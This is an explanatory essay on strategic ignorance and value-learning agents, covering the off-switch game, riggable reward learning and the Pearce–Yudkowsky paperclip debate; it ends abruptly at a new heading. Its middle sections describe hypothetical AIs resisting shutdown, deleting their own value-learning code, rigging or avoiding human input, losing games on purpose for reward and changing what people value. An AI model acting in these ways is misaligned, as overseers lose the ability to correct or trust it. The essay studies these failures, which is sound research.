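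None of these methods works unless the robber believes in it. A homeowner who doesn't know the combination, but can't convince the robber of this, is worse off than one who knows it. A good enough actor could pretend to have gone mad and keep his faculties. Pretending would be harder for an agent whose code other agents can read, so transparency makes real ignorance more useful.

Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Suppose an agent makes itself ignore all threats so that nobody will bother to threaten it. If somebody seriously threatens to blow it up anyway, the agent will ignore that threat too and die. Acquiring the disposition may still have been a good bet, but the agent would have done better with one it could drop in an emergency, if it could have hidden that exception from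 everyone else.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that early news can also hurt people who aren't threatening each other, because it can destroy insurance. Suppose a flood will ruin the harvest of one of two farmers in neighbouring valleys. Each is equally likely to be hit, and neither can prevent it. A harvest is worth 100 coins, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of coins he has. If they agree to share the surviving harvest, each gets 50 coins, for a utility of about 7.1. But if a public forecast reveals which valley will flood before they sign an agreement, the farmer whose harvest is safe won't sign. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore expects a utility of only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so both would vote against issuing it.

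A farmer who could hear the forecast in secret would be glad to. He would sign only if his own valley was going to flood, and would expect about 8.5. Good's theorem still holds for him because nobody reacts to what he has learned.

### When a later self wants something else

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song makes sailors steer towards the rocks. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the standard example of self-binding. The crew give up their hearing for an hour and learn nothing of the song, while Ulysses hears all of it but is kept by the ropes from changing the ship's course.

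A person whose wants change does not always need to be restrained in advance. In a lecture on the website of the Tanner Lectures (2024), Schelling sets aside ordinary changes of mood, such as wanting music at one time and company at another, because a person in one mood does not object to what they want in the other. Ulysses, once tied to the mast, does object to the orders he gave earlier.

In 2000 the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed that such a conflict can make a person refuse free information, which they called strategic ignorance. Suppose a person gives double weight to immediate effects. Tomorrow she can smoke, which will bring 4 units of pleasure at once and some harm later. Today both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she weighs them equally and wants to abstain if the harm is more than 4. Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate and count double,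 so she will abstain only if the harm is more than 8.

She knows that the harm is either 6 or 14, with equal probability. If she doesn't find out which, tomorrow she will expect a harm of 10 and abstain. If she finds out that it is 6, she will smoke and end up 2 worse off by today's standards. If she finds out that it is 14, she will abstain, as she would have anyway. Finding out is therefore worth −1 to her today, even though the information is free. Ignorance helps her because one of the possible harms falls between 4 and 8, where today's self and tomorrow's disagree about whether to smoke. If the harm were either 2 or 18, she should find out, since both selves would want to smoke at 2 and abstain at 18.

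An agent that discounts the future at a constant rate doesn't have this conflict with its future self. The relative weights it gives to two future dates stay the same as those dates approach, so it will use the information tomorrow in the way it prefers today. Even the smoker might do better to limit her future choices than to stay ignorant. If she could keep cigarettes out of the house, she could learn all about the harm and use that knowledge for other purposes, such as deciding how often to see a doctor.

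### Vague probabilities and divided groups

Good's agent has an exact probability for everything. Some theorists think that an agent with little evidence should instead use a range of probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, show that such an agent can sometimes do better by ignoring relevant information, because learning something can widen the range, an effect they call dilation.

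For example, suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent can take a guaranteed 4 or a bet that pays 10 if the coin shows heads. A second coin, whose bias nobody knows, has landed next to it, and somebody offers to tell the agent whether the two match. The agent now assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to the fair coin showing heads. If it hears that the coins match, that probability becomes the chance that the second coin landed heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is just as wide if it hears that they don't match.

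Suppose the agent is cautious and judges each act by its worst expected value. Before the offer, the bet is worth 5, so the agent takes it. After either answer, the bet might be worth 0, so the agent takes the 4. Because it can foresee this switch, it should pay up to 1 not to hear the answer. The example shows that Good's theorem depends on exact probabilities, but the cautious rule may be at fault. An agent that could commit itself to the bet beforehand would lose nothing by hearing the answer, so its later caution is much like the smoker's temptation.

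In "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examine several such exceptions, including some that arise in group decisions. As a simple example, suppose two partners own a firm and must agree on a plan, or they both get nothing. A free report would reveal whether the market will rise or fall, which they consider equally likely. Ann thinks plan A would bring her 8 in a rising market and 2 in a falling one, while Bob thinks it would bring him 2 in a rising market and 8 in a falling one. Both think plan B would bring them 4 each in either market. Without the report, they agree on A and each expects 5. With it, one of them will always prefer B, and if neither gives way they get nothing. Either partner would expect 6 with the report if deciding alone, but together they are better off not reading it.

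### What people would rather not know

In 2016, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel named six motives for deliberate ignorance. People may want to avoid distress or regret, preserve a surprise, perform better, gain a strategic advantage, be fair, or keep the amount of information manageable. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero used a narrower definition, which covers only free information about something the person cares about, and tried to measure how common deliberate ignorance is in that sense.

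They commissioned face-to-face interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population. The interviewers asked about ten things a person might want to know. Here are some of the German answers.

| Would you want to know ... | No |
|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
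| the result of a recorded football match you are watching? | 76.9% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
| whether the sapphire you bought on holiday is real? | 48.6% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% |

Only about 1% of the Germans never chose ignorance, and the Spanish results were similar. People who didn't want to know when their partner would die usually didn't want to know the cause either (a correlation of 0.82 in Germany). But someone's answer about football did little to predict their answer about the afterlife, so the answers aren't evidence of a general lack of curiosity.

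Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the refusals by anticipated regret. Suppose a woman thinks that learning she will die early would make her life worse by 50, learning she will live long would make it better by 20, and learning she will die at an average age would make no difference. On their theory, she minimises her largest possible regret, which is 50 if she asks and 20 if she doesn't, so she doesn't ask. The theory leaves out probabilities. If she had a 10% chance of dying early and a 60% chance of living long, the expected gain from asking would be 0.6 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 7, so an agent that maximised expected utility would ask.

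The evidence that regret explains these refusals is weaker than the evidence that people refuse. The theory predicts that people who avoid risky gambles will also choose ignorance more often. People who were cautious about gains did choose ignorance more often on all ten questions, but by only 4 percentage points on average, and many other explanations could produce a gap that small. The sapphire question doesn't fit the definition, since the test would cost 50 euros and the buyer couldn't return the stone whatever the result. Refusing to pay for an answer that changes nothing is the right choice under Good's theorem. Nobody in the study could have learned the date of their death, so the answers show only what people say about a hypothetical offer.

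### Testing for Huntington's disease

Some people get a similar offer. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness that gradually damages movement, thought and behaviour, usually starting in adulthood. Each child of a parent with the mutation has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show with near certainty whether they have.

Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of Predictive Testing*, collected anonymous records of 9,407 predictive tests for Huntington's disease, taken between 1993 and 2014 at all 23 British centres that offered them. They estimated that 17.4% of people at risk had been tested, or roughly 8,400 tests among 48,000 people. The 48,000 included both adults with a 50% risk at the start and people who became eligible later, whom earlier studies had often left out, making testing look more popular than it was. (Baig, Strong and colleagues (2017)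 corrected the printed formula, which had left out a division by 18.8, the average number of years from first symptoms to death.) The same method gave 15.4% in the Australian state of Victoria. CNN (2016) put the rate in the United States at 7 to 10% in a report on a study by the economist Emily Oster and two Huntington's researchers. They studied about 1,000 people at risk and suggested that many of them may be better off not knowing.

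Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero mention a Canadian study in which only about 10% of people with a family history declined a test. More than 80% of British people at risk go untested, which is hard to reconcile with the Canadian figure unless the two cover different groups. For example, the Canadian figure might cover only people already in touch with a clinic, and the British figure everyone at risk. Not all of the untested chose ignorance, either. Baig and colleagues point out that some don't know a relative has the disease, and others can't easily travel to a clinic or take time off work.

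Many people decide against the test, though. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) lists fear of a bad result and worry about the effect on children among their reasons. A 2024 primer for physicians, *Huntington's disease*, attributes the low demand mainly to the lack of a treatment that would slow the disease. This roughly fits Good's theorem, since an answer is worth less when there is less to do about it. But the result has uses even without such a treatment. Of the people who gave British centres their reasons for taking the test, 57.7% mentioned planning for the future and 23% mentioned decisions about having children. If somebody could use the result in these ways and still refuses the test, either dread or somebody else's reaction must outweigh the benefit.

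In the primer's example of such a reaction, British insurers may ask for the result of a predictive test if a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover. A person who has never taken the test has nothing to disclose, like the farmers before the forecast. One person's test can also reveal the status of a relative who had decided never to find out. If a woman's grandfather had the disease and she tests positive, her father almost certainly carries the mutation too.

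### Which of these reasons would a steadier agent have?

Take an agent with stable goals and good self-control. Hertwig and Engel's motives would apply to it unevenly.

| Motive for ignorance | Human example | Would the steadier agent share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding distress or regret | James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, asked not to learn his genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease | Only if its goals include how it feels |
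| Preserving a surprise | Parents who don't ask their child's sex | Only if it values surprise for its own sake |
| Performing better | A climber who doesn't look down | No, unless knowing the danger makes it clumsier |
| Gaining a strategic advantage | The man staring at his phone | Yes |
| Being fair | A jury that doesn't hear about earlier convictions | Mainly to reassure others |
| Keeping information manageable | A reader who skips most of the news | Yes, since its time and memory are limited |

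Courts keep a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury partly because jurors would give them too much weight. An agent that weighed evidence correctly wouldn't need this protection, but other people might not trust it to be fair unless they could see that it didn't know about the convictions. Like the homeowner, it would then have a reason to remain ignorant because of what others believe it knows.

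Strategic ignorance usually requires only a small gap in knowledge. The homeowner needs not to know one combination, and the farmers need not to know one forecast. Neither would gain from being unable to understand safes or weather in general. An agent that feared blackmail could in principle make itself unable to understand threats, but it would then misread warnings and offers as well. It would give up much less by visibly committing never to pay.

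To use ignorance well, an agent also has to understand the people it is dealing with. The homeowner takes the drug because he can predict what the robber will do once threats stop working, and he expects the robber to believe that he has gone mad. If he had no idea how robbers think, he couldn't tell whether going mad would save his children or get them killed.

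## A machine that learns human values and may stop learning

Most of the agents discussed so far start out knowing their goals. A value learner is built to find out what people value and act on it. Daniel Dewey proposed a formal version in 2011 because he expected an agent that maximised its own reward to work against people whenever its reward conflicted with their wishes.

As *Value learners and wireheading* describes the proposal, the agent starts with several candidate utility functions and a rule for changing their probabilities as it acts and observes. It scores an action by looking at every future the action could lead to:

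value(action) = Σ P(future, given the action) × Σ P(U, given that future) × U(future)

So the agent judges each future by the utility functions it would favour if that future came about. P(U, given that future) could be the probability that people really value U, given the evidence the agent would have by then, or just the weight the agent would by then give to U, for whatever reason. The agent may gain a lot by tampering with the weights in its own code on the second reading, but it gains nothing on the first, because changing those weights doesn't by itself change what people value.

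### Whether to ask

Suppose people value A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and there are only enough resources to provide one. Providing the one they value is worth 1, and providing the other is worth 0.

One agent's fixed goal is to provide whatever people value. If it doesn't ask them, it provides A, and its expected utility is 0.6. If it asks, it will know which option to provide, so its expected utility is 1. It therefore asks, and would give up as much as 0.4 to keep its ability to ask.

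Another agent currently wants A for its own sake, but its designers have given it a learning procedure that will replace this goal with B if people turn out to value B. By the agent's present goal, providing A is worth 1 and providing B is worth 0. If it lets the procedure run, there is a 40% chance that it will end up providing B, so the expected value is 0.6. If it blocks the procedure, the expected value is 1, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to stop itself from learning.

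The two agents may have the same beliefs about people, and both are realistic agents in the sense of Theorem 16, since each protects its current goal. But new information about people helps the first agent work out how to reach its goal, while it changes the second agent's goal.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that learns to rate outcomes from examples people have labelled. It currently gives high ratings to worlds full of cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people. It can predict that more examples would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. If it can delete the part of itself that learns from examples, it may well do so, because this leads to the outcome it now rates highest. Soares thinks designers could try to protect that part of the code but couldn't trust the protection once the system was powerful enough to understand and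 modify itself.

To do this, the system only has to stop what it learns about people from changing its ratings. It can still learn about them, and it would have good reason to keep studying its designers, who might try to repair the learning procedure.

It may be hard to avoid building something like the second agent. Armstrong (2015) argues in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values when it learns new ones. Those values affect how willing it is to learn and how tempted it is to manipulate the process. Armstrong finds a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, but he notes this design may be too restrictive.

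### Better physics and missing concepts

Even an agent that wants to keep learning from people could lose the ability to apply what they taught it. In another of Soares's examples, programmers train a system to make diamond by labelling outcomes by how many correctly arranged carbon atoms they contain. The system then adopts a better theory of physics, based on protons, neutrons and electrons. If its goal still refers to atoms as basic objects, it may find no carbon anywhere and become indifferent between all the outcomes its new theory allows. Its choices would then depend on the tiny remaining chance that the old theory was right. Improving one faculty would have unintentionally disabled another. Concepts such as "person" and "harm" are much harder to translate into a new theory than "carbon atom".

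Removing concepts can have a similar effect. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that removes some of its internal concepts to do better on a narrow measure of success. Concepts such as consent or deception may look redundant because they never raise its score. Once it drops them, it treats people's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions, and can't generalise from them. Its learning procedure still runs, but people can no longer teach the agent about consent. The paper derives this possibility from theory and doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

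### Choosing which parent to ask

Consider an agent that judges the future by whichever goal it ends up with. If A and B are equally easy to provide, it expects a value of 1 whether or not it asks. But if it could achieve only 0.1 with B as its goal, asking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, while making sure it ends up with A is worth 1. The agent will therefore try to influence the answer toward A, even though it has no attachment to A.

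Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when a learning process allows this. Their example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. Banking is the easier goal to achieve, so she gets a reward of 10 if she ends up wanting to be a banker and 1 if she ends up wanting to be a doctor. Whether she can influence the result by choosing which parent to ask depends on what she expects each of them to say.

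| What the child believes | Kind of learning process | What she can do by choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, but she doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent will tell her the same |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Change the answer, but not the odds |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | Riggable | Choose her own goal |

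A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine how probable each goal is, and the agent can only gather evidence about those facts:

P(goal, given the history) = Σ P(goal, given the world) × P(world, given the history)

A process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the probability-weighted average of the goals it might learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second row of the table shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If the parents disagree, the child will become a banker if she asks one and a doctor if she asks the other, so no fact about the world makes either career the right one for her.

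An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward for a White win with the reward for a Black win, so that it gets the reward when its own side loses. The process is still unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of each reward either way, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

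With a riggable process, an agent may even choose an action that lowers its reward under every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking her mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whatever she ends up wanting. She still asks her mother, because she would get 10 − 1 = 9 that way and only 1 by asking her father.

The clearest case of an agent refusing to learn comes from a small computer experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. The agent moved around a grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope, and could ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Both would have said "doctor", and the agent's model of the world already implied this. But until it asked, its learning rule gave each career equal weight, so it valued the money at 5. If it asked, the most it could get was 1. It learned to go straight for the money. After a small penalty for moving, this scored 4.9 by its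 own count but −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it. The researchers built the grid to produce this behaviour, so the experiment shows that the incentive to avoid learning is real, but not how often designers would create it by accident.

Armstrong and colleagues also suggest a remedy. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the message itself. If people instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on, a forged message gives it no information about that reward, and the process is uninfluenceable. The instruction is hard to make precise, though, and the researchers concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. So designers who want to rule out rigging have to settle the learning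 rule in advance, when they know least about how it will behave.

### A reason to leave the off switch working

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to make the best-known argument that a value learner would want to keep hearing from people. In the model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she allows the action exactly when it is good for her, the robot never does worse by letting her decide, and it does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

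Stuart Russell, a co-author, later gave the example of a robot, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of agreeing, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is Good's theorem again, with Alice's answer as the free information.

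The argument requires that the person decide whether to switch off the robot, Rob, based on what Rob's action is worth to her. If the switch were triggered at random, as in a power cut, Rob would have no reason to leave it working. Rob must also be uncertain about what she wants, because a robot that is sure will defer only if it thinks she never makes a mistake. Deferring also makes less sense when the person's judgment is poor, so a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

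If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × (how sharply her chance of agreeing rises with the action's value) − |μ| × P(she overrules its best guess)

The robot should wait if Δ is positive. The first term rises with the robot's uncertainty and falls when the person's choices have little to do with her interests. Designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. This loss in performance grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, so keeping a person in charge is likely to reduce performance most in systems that make the most complicated decisions.

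### Unreliable answers and faulty models

Alice may misspeak, lie or deceive herself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a wrong answer can change Rob's choice. Suppose Rob is fairly confident that Alice would want the hotel, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer were always right, asking would have an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, that falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by booking without asking when ε is above about 1.2%.

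If ε is 2% and Alice says no, there is only about a 16% chance that she really wants the hotel. But Rob would gain 45 on average by booking if she does want it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. Rob would be willing to hear her answer, since he loses nothing by hearing it, but not to be bound by it. So even an agent whose only goal is people's good can be willing to understand them but not to obey them.

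Designers might try to make Rob incapable of suspecting that Alice's answer is misleading. Neth replies that an agent with this gap in its understanding would do badly at many real tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Arguably, Rob is right to overrule Alice, given his beliefs. But designers made Rob uncertain about human values because they couldn't specify those values correctly, and now they have to specify his initial probabilities correctly instead.

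Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a system whose formula for what people value may contain a mistake. The off-switch game comes from this framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

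If θ is 1, the person actually loses 50 from the risky action. There is a 5% chance that the mistake is present and θ is 1, so the expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the person could gain from the system. Telling the system to shut down doesn't help. The system treats the instruction as evidence about θ, but the wrong sign makes the risky action look best whatever θ is, so nothing the person says can change its decision.

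If the programmers force the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can get an expected value of 0.9. But the system will avoid situations in which the button works if it can. If the programmers reward it heavily for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If they compensate it for whatever it would lose, its behaviour depends on details such as whether it can gain a little by reusing the button's parts. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that people can verify, and that the system should have some reason to keep that module.

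A learner can also be misled by a person who behaves perfectly. Suppose a woman wants either tea or coffee. If she wants tea, the only sensible first step is to fill the kettle. If she wants coffee, she might equally well fill the kettle or grind the beans. A robot that starts out 90% sure she wants coffee sees her fill the kettle, and should now think there is an 18% chance that she wants tea. It will go on preparing coffee. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, watching a person take her best action can raise the robot's confidence in the first goal only to a limit short of certainty, no matter how rational she is. The paper proposes that the person act partly to teach, and that the robot interpret her actions with that in mind. For example, the woman might get out the teapot first, even though it saves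 her no time.

### When there is nothing left to ask

The agent that wants to provide whatever people value gains 0.4 by asking when it is 60% sure of the answer. When it is 99% sure, it gains only 0.01, so it stops asking if the downside of asking is greater than that. A system that already knows a lot about human values, as language models do, would start much closer to the point where it stops asking.

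*Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to relying on uncertainty at all. Suppose three goals are equally likely to be right, and an outcome that satisfies one is worthless for the others. If the AI would achieve a value of 9 by pursuing the right goal, it can expect only 3 from guessing. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal with less skill and achieve 6, which is better than guessing. But if the AI can first watch people until it knows which goal is right, it can expect 9. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limit to their model, in which the off switch is the AI's only source of information. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

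Designers could try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal from what people do. But then it would also have little reason to think that people would pursue the right goal after switching it off.

If the AI learns the right goal, it may do no harm when it stops deferring to people. The objection matters when the right goal is not among those the AI considers. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It would have a reason to ask people which colour they like, but not whether they want paperclips.

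The forum post *Updated deference is not a strong argument* defends the use of uncertainty against this objection, but allows that the approach may have other problems. A commenter explains why the objection still matters to many researchers. Uncertainty doesn't make an AI accept correction once it has all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that eventually reaches the right answer. Many researchers think finding one is very difficult, and had hoped that an AI's willingness to be corrected would make it unnecessary.

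People also change their minds, which could give an AI a lasting reason to listen. Suppose it has learned that people value A, and there is a 5% chance each year that they will come to value B instead. If its goal is to provide what people valued when they built it, further listening is worth nothing, and it may delete the ability to save resources. If its goal is to provide what they value at the time, listening is worth up to 0.05 in the first year, and more the longer it has gone without checking their values. But if A is easier to provide than B, an AI with this second goal can cheat in another way, by making sure that people keep valuing A. Neth raises the same worry about Rob, who might find it easier to change what Alice likes than to book her a hotel she would enjoy.

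## The paperclip maximiser that understands suffering

A value learner studies people because its goal refers to them, but an agent that only wants as many paperclips as possible would also study people, because they own the wire and can switch the agent off. In 2013 David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for an end to suffering in all sentient life, argued with Yudkowsky on LessWrong about whether such an agent could understand human suffering and not care about it. Pearce thought that anyone who really understood agony would want it to stop. Yudkowsky thought an agent could learn everything about agony that affects the supply of paperclips and still make paperclips as before.

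### Jane and the cow

They were commenting on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an introduction to rational choice that a user called crazy88 co-wrote. In one of its examples, Jane doesn't know whether the chef at a new restaurant is good. The monkfish might be wonderful or terrible, but anyone can cook an edible hamburger, so under a rule that considers only the worst outcome, she should order the hamburger.

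In a comment in his collection *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce objected that Jane had left out the cow. The cow's wish not to have its throat cut is much stronger than Jane's wish for a burger. Jane acts on the weaker wish because it is the one she can feel. She can't feel her future self's wishes either, but Pearce thinks it would be irrational for her to raid her pension savings for that reason. He calls the sense that one's own point of view is special the "egocentric illusion". Evolution favoured it, but nothing in science supports it. He concludes that an ideally rational agent would act on the stronger wish, whoever had it.

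Other commenters replied that decision theory is about how an agent can get what it wants, and Jane doesn't want what the cow wants. She would be mistaken if she believed the cow's wish was weak because she couldn't feel it, but she could know exactly how strong it is and still not share it.

Pearce's argument also has less force against a paperclip maximiser than against Jane, because the maximiser has no self-centredness to correct. It gives no special weight to its own comfort or survival, and would let people melt it down for wire if that meant more paperclips.

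### The premises

Pearce accepted that a machine with no feelings might turn people into paperclips. He objected when Yudkowsky seemed to suggest that a machine that understood feelings could do the same. The two men were using "understanding" in different senses.

| | Premise | Sense of "understanding" |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Pain as somebody feels it is a real feature of the world | None |
| P2 | A superintelligence understands every fundamental feature of the world | Predictive and by acquaintance |
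| P3 | A mind can understand what agony is like only by feeling it | By acquaintance |
| P4 | Nobody can feel agony and be indifferent to it | By acquaintance, with one's own agony |
| P5 | A mind that fully understood somebody else's agony would feel it as its own and want to end it | By acquaintance, and being moved |
| Y1 | An agent can predict what beings that feel pain will do without feeling pain itself | Predictive |
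| Y2 | To maximise paperclips, an agent only has to predict how many each action will lead to | Predictive |
| Y3 | An agent can always choose the action with the highest prediction, whatever else it knows | Predictive |

Pearce concludes from P1 to P5 that a superintelligence would never cause agony to make paperclips, whereas Yudkowsky concludes from Y1 to Y3 that an agent could be extremely good at making paperclips while causing agony that it predicted in detail.

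Both conclusions could be true if the two men mean different things by "superintelligence". In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce describes a "full-spectrum superintelligence", which understands both how other minds formally work and what it is like to be them. He contrasts it with a "zombie" machine that feels nothing and might fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding the difference. In the comments there, a defender of his view grants that a zombie could take over the world. If so, the definition of superintelligence matters less than whether a very capable agent would need to know what suffering feels like, and whether that knowledge would change what it does.

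Yudkowsky's main challenge was to ask at what point a fact makes a mind act differently, however that mind is built. In a paperclip maximiser, a fact affects behaviour only by changing the predicted number of paperclips. The fact that a factory's fumes cause agony changes that prediction only if the workers will walk out. Pearce doesn't describe any other way for a fact to affect behaviour. He thinks that feelings of pain and pleasure have value built into them, and that nobody understands why.

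Yudkowsky once held a similar view and gave it up in 2003. He thinks people find it convincing because they picture a mind that understands happiness by calling up the feeling of happiness themselves. That feeling comes with an urge to have more of it, so they picture a mind with the same urge. This explains how P5 could seem obvious even if it were false, but it doesn't prove that P5 is false.

He also argued that anyone who rejects his conclusion must claim that a superintelligence can't answer certain factual questions, such as which plan would lead to the most paperclips. If it can answer them, somebody could connect the answers to a machine that carries out the plan. Another participant pointed out that getting useful answers from a general AI might not be easy. Pearce could also reply that a mind able to answer would understand too much to cooperate, but that reply assumes P5 again.

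### Does anyone who refuses to make paperclips understand them?

In one reply, Yudkowsky applies Pearce's standard to the experience of a paperclip maximiser. If nobody can understand an experience without being moved by it, then nobody who declines to make paperclips can know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser. People would then be missing a feature of the world too, and a superintelligence that understood every mind would have to care about paperclips.

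Pearce doubted that any such experience exists. As far as he could tell, things matter to a mind only because of pleasure and pain. He imagined a man whom scientists had conditioned to adore paperclips. If they cut the connections between his idea of a paperclip and his brain's pleasure and pain centres, paperclips would stop seeming wonderful. An intelligent paperclip lover would eventually learn this and realise that the paperclips themselves had never been valuable. Agony, however, is terrible by itself, without any such connection.

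This is a fair account of how a person might come to love paperclips, but it doesn't apply to the machine, which doesn't make them for pleasure and has no pleasure centre to disconnect. If the machine feels nothing, Pearce is right that there is no feeling for people to miss, and the symmetry fails. But the machine would then be pursuing paperclips without feelings, which means an agent doesn't need feelings to pursue something.

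If a machine did feel delight in paperclips, Pearce's remedy for human ignorance of that feeling would be to add the necessary parts to a human brain, much as one might add echolocation to learn what it is like to be a bat. He admitted that he was "floundering" over how someone with both kinds of feeling would choose between them. On his theory, the person ought to want both fewer people in agony and more paperclips, but the theory doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

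The same difficulty arises with feelings that certainly exist. A mind that fully understood a cruel crowd would share the crowd's enjoyment as well as the victim's pain. If the victim's pain counts as −50 and the pleasure of each of 60 spectators counts as +1, the total is +10. A mind that felt everything as its own might then let the show continue. Pearce replies that someone who enjoys another person's panic has misrepresented it. Even if so, the enjoyment is real, and a mind that knows everything would know about it too.

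Pearce accepts that a full-spectrum superintelligence with impartial understanding might do something people wouldn't like, such as rearranging their matter into something more blissful, but he writes that it couldn't "wantonly" hurt them. It could still hurt them for a reason it considered good enough. People don't wantonly hurt themselves either, yet one commenter was willing to accept pain for a good enough reason, such as giving blood. An agent that counts a worker's agony as −1,000 and each paperclip as 1 isn't indifferent to agony, but it will still open a factory that hurts one worker and makes a million paperclips.

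### What Mary learns

Pearce's third premise, that only feeling agony can teach a mind what it is like, resembles an argument by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In 1982 he imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see a ripe tomato and what they will say about it. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought that she learns something new, what it is like to see red, so the physical facts can't have been all the facts.

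David Lewis and other philosophers replied that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising red at a glance and imagining it, without learning a new fact. Others say she learns an old fact in a new way. Jackson himself later rejected his argument. If Lewis is right, a machine that has never felt pain might lack a skill without being ignorant of any fact, which would undermine Pearce's claim that it doesn't know about a real feature of the world.

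Even Jackson's original position is awkward for Pearce. Jackson held in 1982 that the felt quality of an experience has no effect on the physical world. If so, learning what agony is like can't make a machine stop making paperclips, because stopping is a physical event. Pearce needs it to be true both that physical description leaves feelings out and that feelings can change what a physical machine does. He may be able to hold both claims, but the Mary thought experiment supports only the first.

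Mary's case suggests that acquaintance with an experience might add little to prediction. Because she knows every physical fact, she can predict before she leaves the room that she will gasp when she sees the tomato. Real minds don't know every physical fact, so acquaintance can be a useful shortcut for them. Someone who has burned her hand doesn't need a theory of nerves to guess how a burned child will behave.

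People born unable to feel pain are in something like Mary's position. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 of them. These patients judged pain from people's faces about as well as other people did, but they gave lower ratings than others when they had to imagine an injury from a description or watched one without seeing or hearing the victim react. So having felt pain seemed to help mainly when other clues were missing. But the patients had felt fear and sadness and had grown up with people who talked about pain, so the task might be harder for a machine with no feelings.

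In a comment under *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, G Gordon Worley III objects that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would understand others as people do, by reusing the machinery it uses to understand itself. A machine that feels no pain could not understand pain this way, and would have to predict it in some other way, as a meteorologist predicts rain.

Even if prediction did require the feeling, we would still have to ask whether P4 is right that a mind can't feel agony without wanting it to stop. Neurologists have described patients with pain asymbolia, who say that a pinprick hurts but don't seem to mind, and may even smile. Pearce could answer that what they feel isn't agony, since agony includes minding. P4 would then be true of agony, but it would also be easier to suppose that a machine could have the sensation without minding it.

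### If the simulation suffers

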